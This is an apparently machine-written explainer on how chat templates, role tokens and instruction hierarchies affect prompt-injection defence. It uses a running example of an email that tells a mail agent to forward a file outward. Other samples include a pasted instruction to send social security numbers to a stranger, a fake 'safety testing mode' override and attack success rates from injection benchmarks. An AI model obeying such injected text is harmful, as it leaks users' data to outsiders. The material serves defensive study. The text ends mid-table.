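# How chat templates and tool-calling formats affect the safety of language models

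## How a conversation becomes one stream of tokens

A large language model is a program that reads a sequence of small pieces of text, called tokens, and computes which token is likely to come next. Chatbots run on such models, and so do agents, which can also operate other software. The text an agent reads comes from the company that provides the model, the developer who builds an application on it, the user who types requests, and any strangers whose web pages or emails the agent opens. All of this text reaches the model as a single sequence.

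A chat template is the program, usually shipped with the model, that turns a list of messages into a single sequence of tokens and labels each message with a role such as "user" or "assistant". A tool-calling format extends this layout to cover the model's requests to other software and the results that come back. Developers train models to give some roles more authority than others, so an agent's safety depends partly on how well those labels work. For example, an agent that summarises email has to treat each email as material to summarise, even if it contains instructions.

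### Why a base model needs a format

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens and replaces each one with a number, its id. Most models use byte-pair encoding, which builds the vocabulary from sequences of characters that often occur together, so that few tokens cover a lot of text. *核心概念* ("Core Concepts"), the documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models, gives the example of "tokenization", which splits into "token" and "ization". One Qwen token covers about three to four characters of English. Each id selects one row in a table of learned vectors, and the model computes with those vectors.

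From the tokens so far the model produces a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Pretraining adjusts the model to make this product high across a huge body of text. The result is a base model, which continues documents. After a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, because the training text also contains lists of questions. Its output has no markers that the surrounding software can use to detect where one speaker stops and another begins.

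Instruction tuning continues the training on example conversations, all in one fixed layout. Developers commonly count the prediction error only at the positions A that hold the assistant's own words, which gives the loss

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over t in A.

This training objective has no term for authority, so a model learns to prioritize system messages over user messages only to the extent that the example answers do.

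The tuned model still continues a sequence, and its performance depends heavily on the layout it learned. *Chat templates*, a documentation page from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, compares two chat models that different teams tuned from the same base, Mistral-7B. One was trained with instruction tags around each user message, and the other with a marker that names the speaker. Either would perform far worse with the wrong markers. The template usually also has to end by opening an assistant message. If it stops after the user's text, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

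### An email as a list of messages

Suppose an agent manages a mailbox. The harness, the software around the model, gives it one tool to read emails and another to forward files. The user asks for a summary of the newest email. An outsider sent that email, which is a routine note about a meeting except for one sentence instructing the agent to forward a file to an outside address.

The developer's application keeps the conversation as a list. OpenAI's *How to format inputs to ChatGPT models* describes the typical order, with a system message first and then user and assistant messages in alternation, while a separate field lists the tools the model may call. In OpenAI's current format the developer's standing instructions carry the role "developer" instead. When the model is about to write its summary, the list looks like this:

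| Role label | What the message holds | Who wrote the content |
|---|---|---|
| developer | Standing instructions for a mail assistant | Developer |
| user | The request for a summary of the newest email | User |
| assistant | A tool call that asks for the newest email | Model |
| tool | The email, including the sentence about forwarding a file | Outsider |

In the last row, the label "tool" records that the text arrived through a tool, the developer's own mail reader, but a stranger wrote it. The list has no field for provenance, meaning who produced each piece of text. The provider's contribution is not there yet because it enters when the template renders the list.

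### From plain labels to reserved tokens

The earliest chat layouts used ordinary text. A developer typed "User:" before one passage and "Assistant:" before the next, and the model continued the pattern because its training text contained many transcripts. The PyTorch tutorial *Fine-Tuning Llama3 with Chat Data* still includes a similar template, which has a line asking for a summary, then the dialogue, a row of dashes, and the word "Summary:" for the model to continue from. Under such a layout, the outsider's email would sit between two lines of the application's text. If the email itself contained a line beginning "User:", that label would consist of the same characters as one from the application.

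OpenAI introduced a structured alternative, Chat Markup Language (ChatML), in March 2023, when it opened the model behind ChatGPT to outside developers. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* describes a move from unstructured text to a sequence of messages with metadata, and notes that the model still receives the input as tokens. ChatML added reserved tokens, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines as vocabulary entries with a structural meaning and no linguistic content. One reserved token opens each message and another closes it. The role name follows the opening token as a plain word, followed by a line break and the content. Microsoft's *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)* confirms that OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on these reserved tokens.

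The GitHub user edwardzjl (2023) preserved a copy of OpenAI's own description of the format in *openai's chat markup language*. It gives two ways to write down a conversation. In the first, markers are separate objects in a list, so nothing a user types can become one. The second is a single raw string, which OpenAI labelled unsafe because a user could type the text of a marker. OpenAI wrote that because role labels let the model tell the developer's instructions from the user's, they gave "an opportunity to mitigate and eventually solve injections". But OpenAI acknowledged in the same document that it had so far trained on only a few system messages, and that its models were influenced much more by user examples. It advised developers whose system instructions failed to try moving them into a user message.

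Meta used a different format for Llama 2 in July 2023. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* shows the system text inside the first user message, between a separate pair of tags. The tags for system text and user messages were ordinary text rather than reserved tokens. In PyTorch's tutorial, the tokenizer splits the tag that opens a user message into three ordinary ids (518, 25580 and 29962) and the system tag into four. Only the marks for the start and end of a sequence have reserved ids, 1 and 2.

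With Llama 3, in 2024, Meta changed every marker into a reserved token with its own vector and gave the system message its own place. The role name now appears between two header markers. The base model's vocabulary also contains these tokens, but PyTorch notes that they are untrained there, so the markers work only after instruction tuning. Meta's *Llama 3.1* added a fourth role for tool output, called "ipython" after an interactive Python program. It also split the end marker in two, one to signal to the harness that the model has finished its turn and the other to signal that the model is waiting for a tool to run. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* for Llama 4 lists a role named "tool" but explains that the prompt template still uses "ipython".

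Alibaba's Qwen models kept the ChatML markers. According to their documentation, the vocabulary has 151,646 entries, 151,643 of them from byte-pair encoding. The other three mark the start of a message, the end of a message and the end of a document. The Qwen3 layout puts text tags around each tool definition, tool call and tool result, but it has no separate role for results. According to Qwen, "Tool results are treated as special user messages", so the outsider's email would reach the model inside a message labelled "user", with only an inner pair of tags to distinguish it from the real user's request.

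Qwen's templates also show that a template can do more than insert markers. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) goes through the code, which is written in a small templating language called Jinja. When a developer turns reasoning off, the template writes an empty reasoning block at the start of the assistant's reply, and the model continues as though it had already finished reasoning. The template also finds the last user message that is not a tool result and deletes the model's reasoning from every reply before it. Qwen3 has no default system prompt, whereas Qwen2.5 had one stating that Alibaba Cloud created the model.

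*TemplateFuzz* (Shen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) divides Qwen2.5's template into five elements: the system message, the user and assistant messages, the role names, the delimiters between sections, and the closing hint that starts the model's reply. Most current templates have the same five in some form. ChatML's markers have spread well beyond OpenAI. For example, Liquid AI's *chat template* for its LFM3 models uses them with a separate "tool" role.

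### Harmony

OpenAI published its Harmony format in August 2025 with gpt-oss, two models whose weights anyone can download. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the format uses reserved tokens to mark message boundaries and keywords to identify each message's author and recipient. OpenAI used the same tokenizer in every stage of training. It extends GPT-4o's tokenizer to a total of 201,088 tokens.

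Each message begins with a start marker and a header, which names the role and may also name a channel and a recipient. A content marker separates the header from the text, and an end marker closes the message. OpenAI ranks the five roles from most to least authority: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The system role holds the model's identity, the date, the reasoning effort and any built-in tools. The developer role holds what most people would call the system prompt, along with the developer's tool definitions.

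The three channels are new. They apply to the assistant's output and indicate who should see it:

- *Final* is the answer for the user.
- *Analysis* is the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering. The guide that OpenAI (2025) published with the format warns developers not to show it to users, because OpenAI did not train it to the same safety standard as final answers.
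- *Commentary* carries most tool calls, and sometimes a short plan that the user is meant to read.

A channel is a word in a header that the model itself writes. The harness is responsible for hiding the analysis text and running tool calls. It also edits the conversation history between turns. Once the model has given a final answer, developers should drop the earlier chain of thought from the next input, but keep it while a series of tool calls is under way.

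Rendered in Harmony, the email example has seven parts. Marker names are in italics below, and "text" or "words" stands for ordinary token ids.

| Part | Rendered string, markers in words | Token ids | Who wrote the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| System message | *start*, "system", *content*, identity, date, effort and channel list, *end* | 200006, word, 200008, text, 200007 | Provider |
| Developer message | *start*, "developer", *content*, instructions and tool definitions, *end* | 200006, word, 200008, text, 200007 | Developer |
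| User message | *start*, "user", *content*, the request for a summary, *end* | 200006, word, 200008, text, 200007 | User |
| Reasoning | *start*, "assistant", *channel*, "analysis", *content*, a note that the email must be fetched, *end* | 200006, 173781, 200005, 35644, 200008, text, 200007 | Model |
| Tool call | *start*, "assistant", *channel*, "commentary" and the tool's name, *data type*, "json", *content*, arguments, *call* | 200006, 173781, 200005, words, 200003, word, 200008, text, 200012 | Model |
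| Tool result | *start*, the tool's name and the recipient, *channel*, "commentary", *content*, the email, *end* | 200006, words, 200005, word, 200008, text, 200007 | Outsider |
| Opening of the reply | *start*, "assistant" | 200006, 173781 | Template |

The first row can vary with the serving software, which writes the system message when people run gpt-oss on their own machines. In vLLM, a popular open-source server, a file called *harmony utils* fills in the identity, the date and the reasoning effort. One of its settings also appends the developer's instructions to the identity line, which puts the developer's words under the "system" label.

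OpenAI has published the token ids of one complete reply, the model's answer to "What is 2 + 2?" with its short chain of thought. Only seven of the 36 tokens are markers. The answer itself is 17, 659, 220, 17, 314, 220, 19, 13. Role names are ordinary vocabulary, so token 173781 is just the word "assistant", and it counts as a role because of its position.

The word "forward" in the outsider's email also has the same id as it would in the user's request, so the model looks up the same vector in the table. Only its position differs, because it follows a different header. The model has to infer from the surrounding tokens that this "forward" is part of a document and that nobody with authority asked for it.

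### Prompt injection, and two ways to measure it

In a prompt injection, a model treats text from a less trusted source as an instruction from a more trusted one. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, attribute this to language models working directly on text, "lacking a formal way to distinguish instructions from data". They distinguish two forms. In a direct injection, the user supplies the text, for instance to override the developer's system prompt. In an indirect injection, the text arrives in third-party data that the model retrieves. The email is an attempted indirect injection, which succeeds if the agent forwards the file. The user may never see the injected sentence.

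Research on indirect prompt injection often uses two benchmarks, whose attack success rates measure different things. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) pairs each of 17 user requests with each of 62 attacker instructions, giving 1,054 cases. Each case starts just after the agent has received one poisoned tool result, and the attack succeeds if the agent then calls the tool the attacker specified. If the attack aims to steal data, the agent must also send the data to the attacker.

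In one comparison, the researchers prompted GPT-4 to write out its tool use under plain-text headings such as "Action" and "Observation", and it followed the attacker's instructions in 23.6% of valid cases. A version that OpenAI had fine-tuned for tool calls did so in 6.6%. When the researchers put a stock phrase about ignoring earlier instructions before the attack, the rates were 47.0% and 7.1%. The two versions differed in both format and training, so the gap cannot be attributed to format alone.

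AgentDojo runs an agent through a whole task in a simulated office, Slack, travel or banking environment. The agent chooses its own tool calls, up to 18 in a row, and encounters the injection along the way. The attack counts as successful only if the attacker's goal has been reached, for example if the money has left the account. Fixed code checks this, because a language model judge would read the same injection and might also be misled by it.

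The first version of the benchmark had 97 user tasks and 629 pairings of a task with an attack. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 pairings, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used the benchmark to compare 13 models from six providers. An agent can have a low attack success rate because it ignores the injected instructions or because it tries to follow them and fails. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the more capable models of 2024 tended to be easier to attack, and suggested that weaker models often could not complete the attacker's task even when the injection had worked.

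## What each role is allowed to decide

Whether an agent should act on a sentence depends on who is entitled to give it instructions. AI companies set out the rules for this in documents separate from the message format, then train their models to follow them. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, is the most explicit about roles. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both.

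The October 27, 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec sets out the full order of authority, which it calls the chain of command (OpenAI, 2025). A year later, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". Both editions describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that the models do not fully meet this standard.

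### OpenAI's levels of authority

| Level | Where its instructions come from | What can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec and its detailed policies | Nothing in the conversation |
| System | The Model Spec, and system messages from OpenAI | Root rules; OpenAI's system messages can also change the Model Spec's system-level rules |
| Developer | Developer messages, and some defaults in the Model Spec | Root and system rules; developers can explicitly replace the defaults |
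| User | User messages, and some defaults in the Model Spec | Any higher level; users and developers can explicitly replace the defaults |
| Guideline | The Model Spec only | Any higher level, even by implication |
| No authority | Assistant and tool messages, quoted or untrusted text, attachments, images and other media | Does not apply, because the model should treat this content as information |

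Most root rules are prohibitions, for example on helping to cause catastrophic or physical harm. If two of them conflict, the model should default to doing nothing. OpenAI gives the example of a system message that announces a "safety testing mode" and tells the model to ignore all safety policies. The model should still refuse a prohibited request, because even OpenAI's own system messages rank below root rules.

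The lower levels consist largely of defaults. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that having few fixed rules and many adjustable ones gives users and developers as much freedom as safety allows. Only an explicit instruction can override user-level defaults, such as objectivity. Guidelines can also be overridden implicitly, as when a user lifts the guideline against swearing by asking for a realistic pirate.

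Mowshowitz reports that the October 2026 edition moved an important rule for agents from root to user level. Under this rule, the model should limit the side effects of its actions, especially irreversible ones. OpenAI's examples of side effects include sending emails and deleting files. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though when Mowshowitz consulted Anthropic's Claude Opus, Claude Opus's answer was that it made no practical difference. A user can now explicitly waive the rule. A tool result cannot, since it has no authority, but that protection fails if the model mistakes a tool result for the user's own words.

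### Finding the instructions that apply

OpenAI also gives a procedure for working out which instructions count in a given conversation:

1. Collect the candidates. These are all the instructions in the Model Spec, plus any that appear as unquoted plain text in system, developer or user messages.
2. Give each candidate the authority level of the section or message that contains it.
3. Drop a candidate if it conflicts with an applicable instruction at a higher level, if a later message at the same level supersedes it, or if it is probably a mistake.
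4. Follow the rest.

In the email example, the candidates from the conversation are the developer's standing instructions and the user's request for a summary. The outsider's sentence about forwarding a file is excluded at the first step because it is in a tool message, so the model does not have to weigh it against anything or decide whether forwarding the file would do harm.

The third step takes more judgement, because a request can conflict with an instruction's intent as well as its wording. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer sets up the model as an agent for a recipe app, and a user asks it for sports news. The developer never banned sports, but the model should decline and offer to help with cooking. OpenAI also tells the model not to let lower-level text influence how it interprets higher-level rules, whether that text is a command to ignore earlier instructions, a moral plea,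 or a clever argument about what the rules mean.

Models now also carry over information from earlier conversations, and a remembered preference has no obvious place in this order. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), under the new edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, a preference that the model infers from context never overrides an explicit instruction at the same level or above. A developer's written instruction therefore takes precedence over anything the model has inferred about the user.

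### Why last place differs from no authority

Harmony ranks tool messages last, while the Model Spec excludes them from the ranking. The outcome is the same under both rules whenever a tool result contradicts the user, but it can differ when there is no contradiction.

Ranking the roles settles conflicts between their instructions. The user asked for a summary and didn't mention forwarding files, and the developer may not have either, so the outsider's instruction to forward them contradicts nobody. If it were just the lowest-ranked instruction, the agent could follow it along with all the others. Under the Model Spec, however, the outsider's text doesn't count as an instruction at all.

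Earlier editions used a ranking too. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* gives the first edition's order as platform, developer, user and then tool. By the second major edition, covered in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, "untrusted text" had taken the last place. But the first edition already had a separate rule that the model must treat instructions inside quoted text and tool outputs as information. That rule excludes the outsider's sentence, and a developer who reads only the ranking in the Harmony guide will miss the rule.

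Harmony ranks the assistant role above tools, but the Model Spec gives assistant messages no authority. The stricter rule makes sense because OpenAI's API lets developers submit "assistant" messages that the model never wrote. The label is therefore poor evidence that the model wrote a message, and an application that copies a stranger's text into an assistant message gives the model a false record of its own past statements.

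Some of the mismatch follows from how OpenAI divides the work. It calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and keeps token formats out of it, because formats may change while the intended behaviour stays the same. Format designers then have to work out how to encode the distinctions the rules depend on.

### Lending authority to a document

Agents would be much less useful if they ignored all instructions in files. A programmer who asks a coding agent to add a feature usually wants it to follow the project's README. OpenAI handles this by letting an instruction that has authority delegate some of it to quoted text or a tool result.

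In one example, a developer's message for a shop's customer service agent includes a user's preferences in quotation marks. The developer tells the model to use them for style but ignore anything that would affect the substance of its replies. The preferences are that the model end each reply with a thank-you line and grant any shipping discount the user requests. When the user then asks for free shipping, the model should refuse and add the thank-you line. Refusing without the thank-you line also counts as a violation, because the developer delegated authority over style.

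Delegation can also be implicit, as with the README, and then the model has to judge how far it extends. OpenAI says the model should ignore instructions that clearly have nothing to do with the task and follow those that the user clearly intended and that carry little risk. If the user might have intended an instruction but it could have serious side effects, the model should ask. In other cases it should make its best guess and state the assumption prominently. It should also consider the source, trusting an instruction file in the project's own directory more than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and a random web page not at all.

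Even when a user has explicitly delegated a task, the assistant should sometimes check with them before acting. In OpenAI's example, a user tells the assistant to follow the security instructions on a company wiki, where an attacker has added an instruction to turn off two-factor authentication. The assistant should stop and ask the user to confirm. KIberblick describes a related example from the 2026 edition, in which an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user first if the payee's bank details have changed.

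If the user of the mail agent had written "do whatever the newest email asks", that would have given the email's forwarding instruction some authority. Sending a file to an outside address is hard to reverse, so OpenAI's advice implies that the agent should still ask the user first. The message format has no field for delegation, so the model has to infer from ordinary sentences what the user delegated, to which document, and for what purpose.

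### Other people's words in the user role

OpenAI defines the user role as input from end users, but also as a "catch-all for data" that the model should have. A user message may therefore contain text that the user never wrote. In an API application, the model cannot determine whether there is an end user separate from the developer.

Quotation is the main way to separate the two kinds of text. The model should treat anything in quotation marks, or in a data format such as JSON, as having no authority, even inside a user message. But people often paste text without marking it. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for help turning an article into an email to colleagues and pastes the article in unmarked. The pasted text ends with an instruction to search the user's mail for social security numbers and send any matches to a stranger.

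Taken literally, the procedure gives that line user authority, because it is unquoted plain text in a user message. OpenAI addresses this by asking the model to infer where the pasted text begins and ends, and to treat it as if it were quoted. The model should help with the email, point out the odd instruction and ask whether the user meant it. This is sensible advice, but it means that a model can read every role label correctly and still obey the attacker if it misjudges where the user's own words end.

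### How Anthropic and Google assign authority

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models calls Anthropic, operators and users Claude's "principals", meaning the parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to. Operators are the companies and individuals who build products on Claude. Anthropic generally gets the most trust and users the least, but the order is not strict. For instance, an operator can restrict what Claude does for users but cannot direct it to work against their basic interests. Documents, search results and tool outputs are not principals. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take into account that the email contains them but should not treat them as commands.

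Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's reliance on rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. Both approaches lead to the same answer for the outsider's email, but the message formats differ more. Anthropic built its API around two message roles, user and assistant, with a separate field for the operator's system prompt. Tool results go inside user messages, in blocks with their own type. The email would therefore be labeled "user", much as it is in Qwen's template, and the model would have to use the block type to tell it from the user's request. A model that gave every instruction the authority of the message around it, as in OpenAI's second step, would wrongly give the email's instructions the user's authority unless it also treated the block as quoted text.

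Anthropic has the most authority in its scheme but no role in the message list. Claude is supposed to be suspicious of any message that claims to come from Anthropic, which is reasonable because nothing in the format could confirm the claim.

Google's Gemini API also has two message roles, "user" and "model", and a separate field for system instructions. Google's documentation gives mostly practical advice and does not set out a chain of command like OpenAI's. It suggests using system instructions for things like a persona or an output format, and warns that they do not fully prevent jailbreaks or leaks.

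### Who writes the system prompt

The label "system" means different things in different formats. In ChatML, developers wrote the system message. Under the Model Spec, only OpenAI may supply one, and developers might not know that it exists or what it contains. OpenAI has set some limits on how it uses system messages, and it promises never to use them to intentionally compromise objectivity in products like ChatGPT. In Anthropic's API, the system prompt belongs to the operator, the closest counterpart to the developer in OpenAI's scheme.

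OpenAI can reserve the system role for itself only on its own servers. Elsewhere, the serving software fills in the system message. With the vLLM setting described earlier, gpt-oss receives a developer's text under the system role, which the Model Spec reserves for OpenAI.

Some templates have no system role. Google's Gemma 2 has only user and model turns, and its template stops with an error if the conversation begins with a system message, so developers had to put their standing instructions in the first user message. Gemma 3's template does this automatically by copying the system text into the start of the first user turn. The application's message list still contains two messages with different roles, but the model receives one user message with no marker between the developer's words and the user's. Google added a proper system role in Gemma 4, in 2026.

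Merging the two also affects what happens when instructions conflict. Under OpenAI's procedure, a later message overrides an earlier one at the same level. If a developer's instructions are inside the first user message, they have only user-level authority, so any later user message could override them. Google did not train Gemma on OpenAI's rules, but if a model learned a similar preference for recent instructions, nothing in the rendered text would show that the developer's opening paragraph deserved more weight.

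An application may also add a system message partway through a conversation, for example to tell the model that the user has switched accounts. Under OpenAI's procedure, the new message would replace any earlier system instruction it contradicts, but the template determines whether the model receives it as a system message. Qwen3's template leaves the message in place with its system label. Qwen3.5's template accepts a system message only at the beginning and otherwise raises an error. The error is inconvenient, but it alerts the developer that the format doesn't support a system message there, whereas Gemma 3's silent merging gives no warning.

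### Untrusted text as a content type

Most of these difficulties come from using one label to show both who is speaking and how much to trust the text. OpenAI's Model Spec partly addresses this by defining a message's content as a sequence of chunks, each of which can be text, "untrusted text", or media such as images. A developer could then put a stranger's email inside any message and mark only that part as having no authority.

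OpenAI strongly advises developers to use these untrusted-text blocks "when available", and otherwise to put the data in YAML, JSON or XML. It warns that without such formatting, it can be extremely difficult for a model to tell injected instructions from the developer's. It also says that some of the features it defines are still in development, and refers readers to the API documentation for what developers can use. In 2025, OpenAI's Responses API accepted text, images and files as input, with no separate type for untrusted text.

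One developer tried to improvise the feature that year and described the attempt in an OpenAI forum post, *Regarding the “untrusted_text blocks” Described in the Model Spec*. The developer escaped the incoming text, put it in a code block labeled "untrusted_text", and asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for meeting minutes. The model seemed to treat the text as data, and the developer asked whether the format was correct. Another user replied that GPT-3.5 Turbo predated the untrusted-text idea, and that GPT-4.1 had been less likely to obey attempted overrides inside such blocks. Neither gave any numbers, and the other user did not settle whether the format was correct.

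The improvised label was ordinary text inside a user message. It could work only to the extent that the model connected those words with a rule about authority. If the developer had not escaped the input, an outsider could also have ended the code block early by typing the characters that close it. With a real content type, the application would set the label in a separate field, and the template could render it with reserved tokens.

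## How models are trained to rank roles, and how well they do it

Models learn some deference to the system role even when nobody trains them to defer. *When Context Gets Root* (2026), a study of privilege in agent harnesses, notes that modern training data consists largely of conversations with labeled roles, in which the assistant nearly always does what the system prompt asks. Since 2024, developers have also trained models directly to defer, using conversations in which two roles give conflicting instructions.

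### Training examples for a hierarchy

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to prioritize system messages over user messages, and user messages over text from tools. They called a lower-level instruction aligned if it fits the goals of the higher levels, as when a user asks a car salesman bot to speak Spanish. The model should follow such instructions. A misaligned instruction either contradicts those goals or is unrelated to them, as when the user asks the same bot to explain the Navier-Stokes equation. The model should ignore it, or refuse if ignoring it leaves nothing to do.

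For aligned instructions, a language model writes a compound request, such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish", and splits it into "write a poem", "use Spanish" and "use 20 lines". The researchers put these pieces at different levels of the conversation. The target response is the poem the model would have written if the whole request had been in the system message.

For misaligned instructions, the training target is usually the answer the model would have given without seeing them. The model that supplies these answers is itself vulnerable to such instructions, so for tasks like summarising a text, Wallace and colleagues added a temporary system message telling it not to follow any instructions in the text. They used GPT-4 to find and discard answers that followed the injected instructions anyway. They then trained on the rest with the temporary message removed, so the model learns to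 act as if the message were always there.

For web browsing, they used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model that writes injections into search results. The training target was the original answer to the clean results. In the mail example, the target would be a summary that leaves out the sentence about forwarding a file. A model trained on such targets learns to ignore the sentence without mentioning it, whereas under OpenAI's later Model Spec, the assistant should point out an odd instruction in pasted text.

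Wallace and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on these examples, followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback. They report that resistance to attacks was up to 63 percentage points higher than in a comparison model that had the same training without the hierarchy data. The largest gain was on attempts to extract the system prompt. Resistance was also up to 34 points higher on types of attack left out of the training data, including jailbreaks and injections through tools other than the browser. Describing the hierarchy in a system message, with no extra training, worked much less well.

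The programmer Willison (2024) objected that "improved" is not good enough for security, because an attacker who faces lower odds of success will try harder. Wallace and colleagues themselves expected their models to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

### Privilege levels and conflicts

Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, give a formal version of the hierarchy. A message is a piece of content m with a privilege level ℓ(m), which comes from a totally ordered set:

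system ≻ user ≻ history ≻ tool

A context C is a list of such messages in order of time. Within a context, each message has an instruction component ψ_I(m, C), the behaviour it asks for, and a data component ψ_D(m, C), the material to be processed. The instruction component can be empty. If I(C) is the set of all non-empty instruction components, the instructions the model should obey are

A(C) = I(C) \ { i : some j in I(C) has a higher level than i and conflicts with i }

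The context appears inside ψ_I because the same text can be data in one conversation and an instruction in another. In Kariyappa and Suh's example, a system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the company, and an outsider emails to ask when the next model will be released. If the user asked for a summary of new emails, the question is data and the agent reports it. If the user asked the agent to respond to new emails, the same question implies an instruction to answer, which conflicts with the system prompt. A label on the tool result containing the email can record its privilege level, but whether the result contains an instruction depends on the rest of the conversation.

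A lot then depends on what counts as a conflict. For OpenAI's newer training work, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, start with the set B₀ of all possible responses and go down the roles in order of priority. Each role i contributes the set Cᵢ of responses it would accept:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that intersection is non-empty, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

Taken literally, this rule makes the model obey the outsider in the mail example. Some responses both summarise the email and forward the file, so the intersection is not empty, and the rule allows only those responses. The outsider's instruction has the lowest priority, but the model still follows it because it doesn't conflict with anything above it. Kariyappa and Suh prevent this by counting any action outside the scope that higher levels authorised as a conflict. Wallace and colleagues avoided the problem more crudely,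 by treating every instruction found during browsing or tool use as misaligned.

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a five-level hierarchy and notes that no published training method had used more than three or four levels. Its training loss depends on the severity of each violation.

### Reinforcement learning against an attacker

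Supervised training needs a good written answer for every conflict between instructions, while reinforcement learning only needs a way to score what the model writes. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists three ways reinforcement learning can go wrong. The model may rank the instructions correctly but fail because they are complicated. A language model acting as judge may give the wrong score. The model being trained may also learn that refusing everything earns a high reward.

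Guo and colleagues built the IH-Challenge dataset around these problems. Each task has an easy high-priority instruction, such as "Only answer 'Yes' or 'No'", an empty slot for a lower-priority message, and a short Python program that checks the response. The attacker controls only the slot, so the check stays valid whatever the attacker writes. Each training step works as follows:

1. An attacker model without safety guardrails proposes a message for the slot.
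2. It tries the message on the current version of the model in training, sees whether the response passed the check, and revises the message until it stops or runs out of attempts.
3. The final message goes into the slot, and the model in training answers several times.
4. The Python program scores the answers, and an update to the model's weights makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

One group of tasks works the other way round. For instance, the system message may give a password and add that it is not confidential, so that a refusal to reveal it counts as a failure. Guo and colleagues also mixed in ordinary tasks to preserve the model's other abilities. They applied the training to GPT-5-Mini:

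| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| User against system message, correct | 84% | 95% |
| Developer against system message, correct | 86% | 86% |
| OpenAI's fixed set of prompt injections, resisted | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, an outside benchmark, passed | 88% | 91% |
| Tasks broken by paid human attackers | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |

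The human result is more informative than the perfect score on the fixed injections, because the 127 human attackers could refine their messages and earned bounties for success. They still broke about one task in nine, with an average of 52 attempts per task across all tasks. When Guo and colleagues trained a new attacker against the finished model, the attacker's success rate kept rising during training. The model also showed no improvement when developer and system messages conflicted, although both rank above the user.

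OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes training an attacker model, GPT-Red, together with defender models. The attacker is rewarded for causing a valid failure, such as a successful injection, and the defenders are rewarded for resisting the attack and finishing the original task. A defender that just refuses gets no reward. In each scenario the attacker controls one specific thing, such as the body of an email, part of a file or the output of a tool. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios from an earlier injection contest, compared with 13% for human attackers. OpenAI has used GPT-Red or its precursors in training each production model since GPT-5.3, and GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections.

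Scores on OpenAI's own hierarchy tests are now close to 100%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model resists 99.99% of direct injections. Its resistance to indirect injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Indirect attacks, the kind that threaten an email agent, therefore still succeed about twenty times as often as direct ones in these tests.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that percentages such as the previous model's scores count attempts in OpenAI's test environments and do not give the probability of a real breach. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in about 330 attempts. The security company Gray Swan tested repeated attempts with 1,810 selected attacks. Over 15 attempts per scenario, it estimated an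 attack success rate of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was tested with its safeguards enabled, so its lower rate may not be due to training alone.

### Formatting conflicts and social authority

A model can resist attacks and still be unreliable when two ordinary instructions conflict. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The study combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of contradictory formatting rules and gave each rule in a pair priority in turn, for a total of 1,200 cases. In one case, the system message requires at least ten sentences, but the user asks for a blog post of fewer than five.

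When given only one of the rules, the models obeyed it 75% to 91% of the time. When the system message's rule conflicted with the user's, the models obeyed the system message less often, from an average of 9.6% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen to 45.8% for GPT-4o mini. Telling GPT-4o in the system message that it must always follow the rule raised its score to 63.8% on the simpler prompts, the highest in the study. The models seldom mentioned the conflict. When GPT-4o did, it almost never sided with the user, which Geng and colleagues attribute to the training that Wallace and colleagues introduced. However, about half of those answers satisfied neither rule.

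The researchers then put both rules in a single user message and attributed them to people or sources of different standing. The table shows how often three of the models followed the rule from the higher-ranked source, counting only answers that followed exactly one rule.

| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* paper over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
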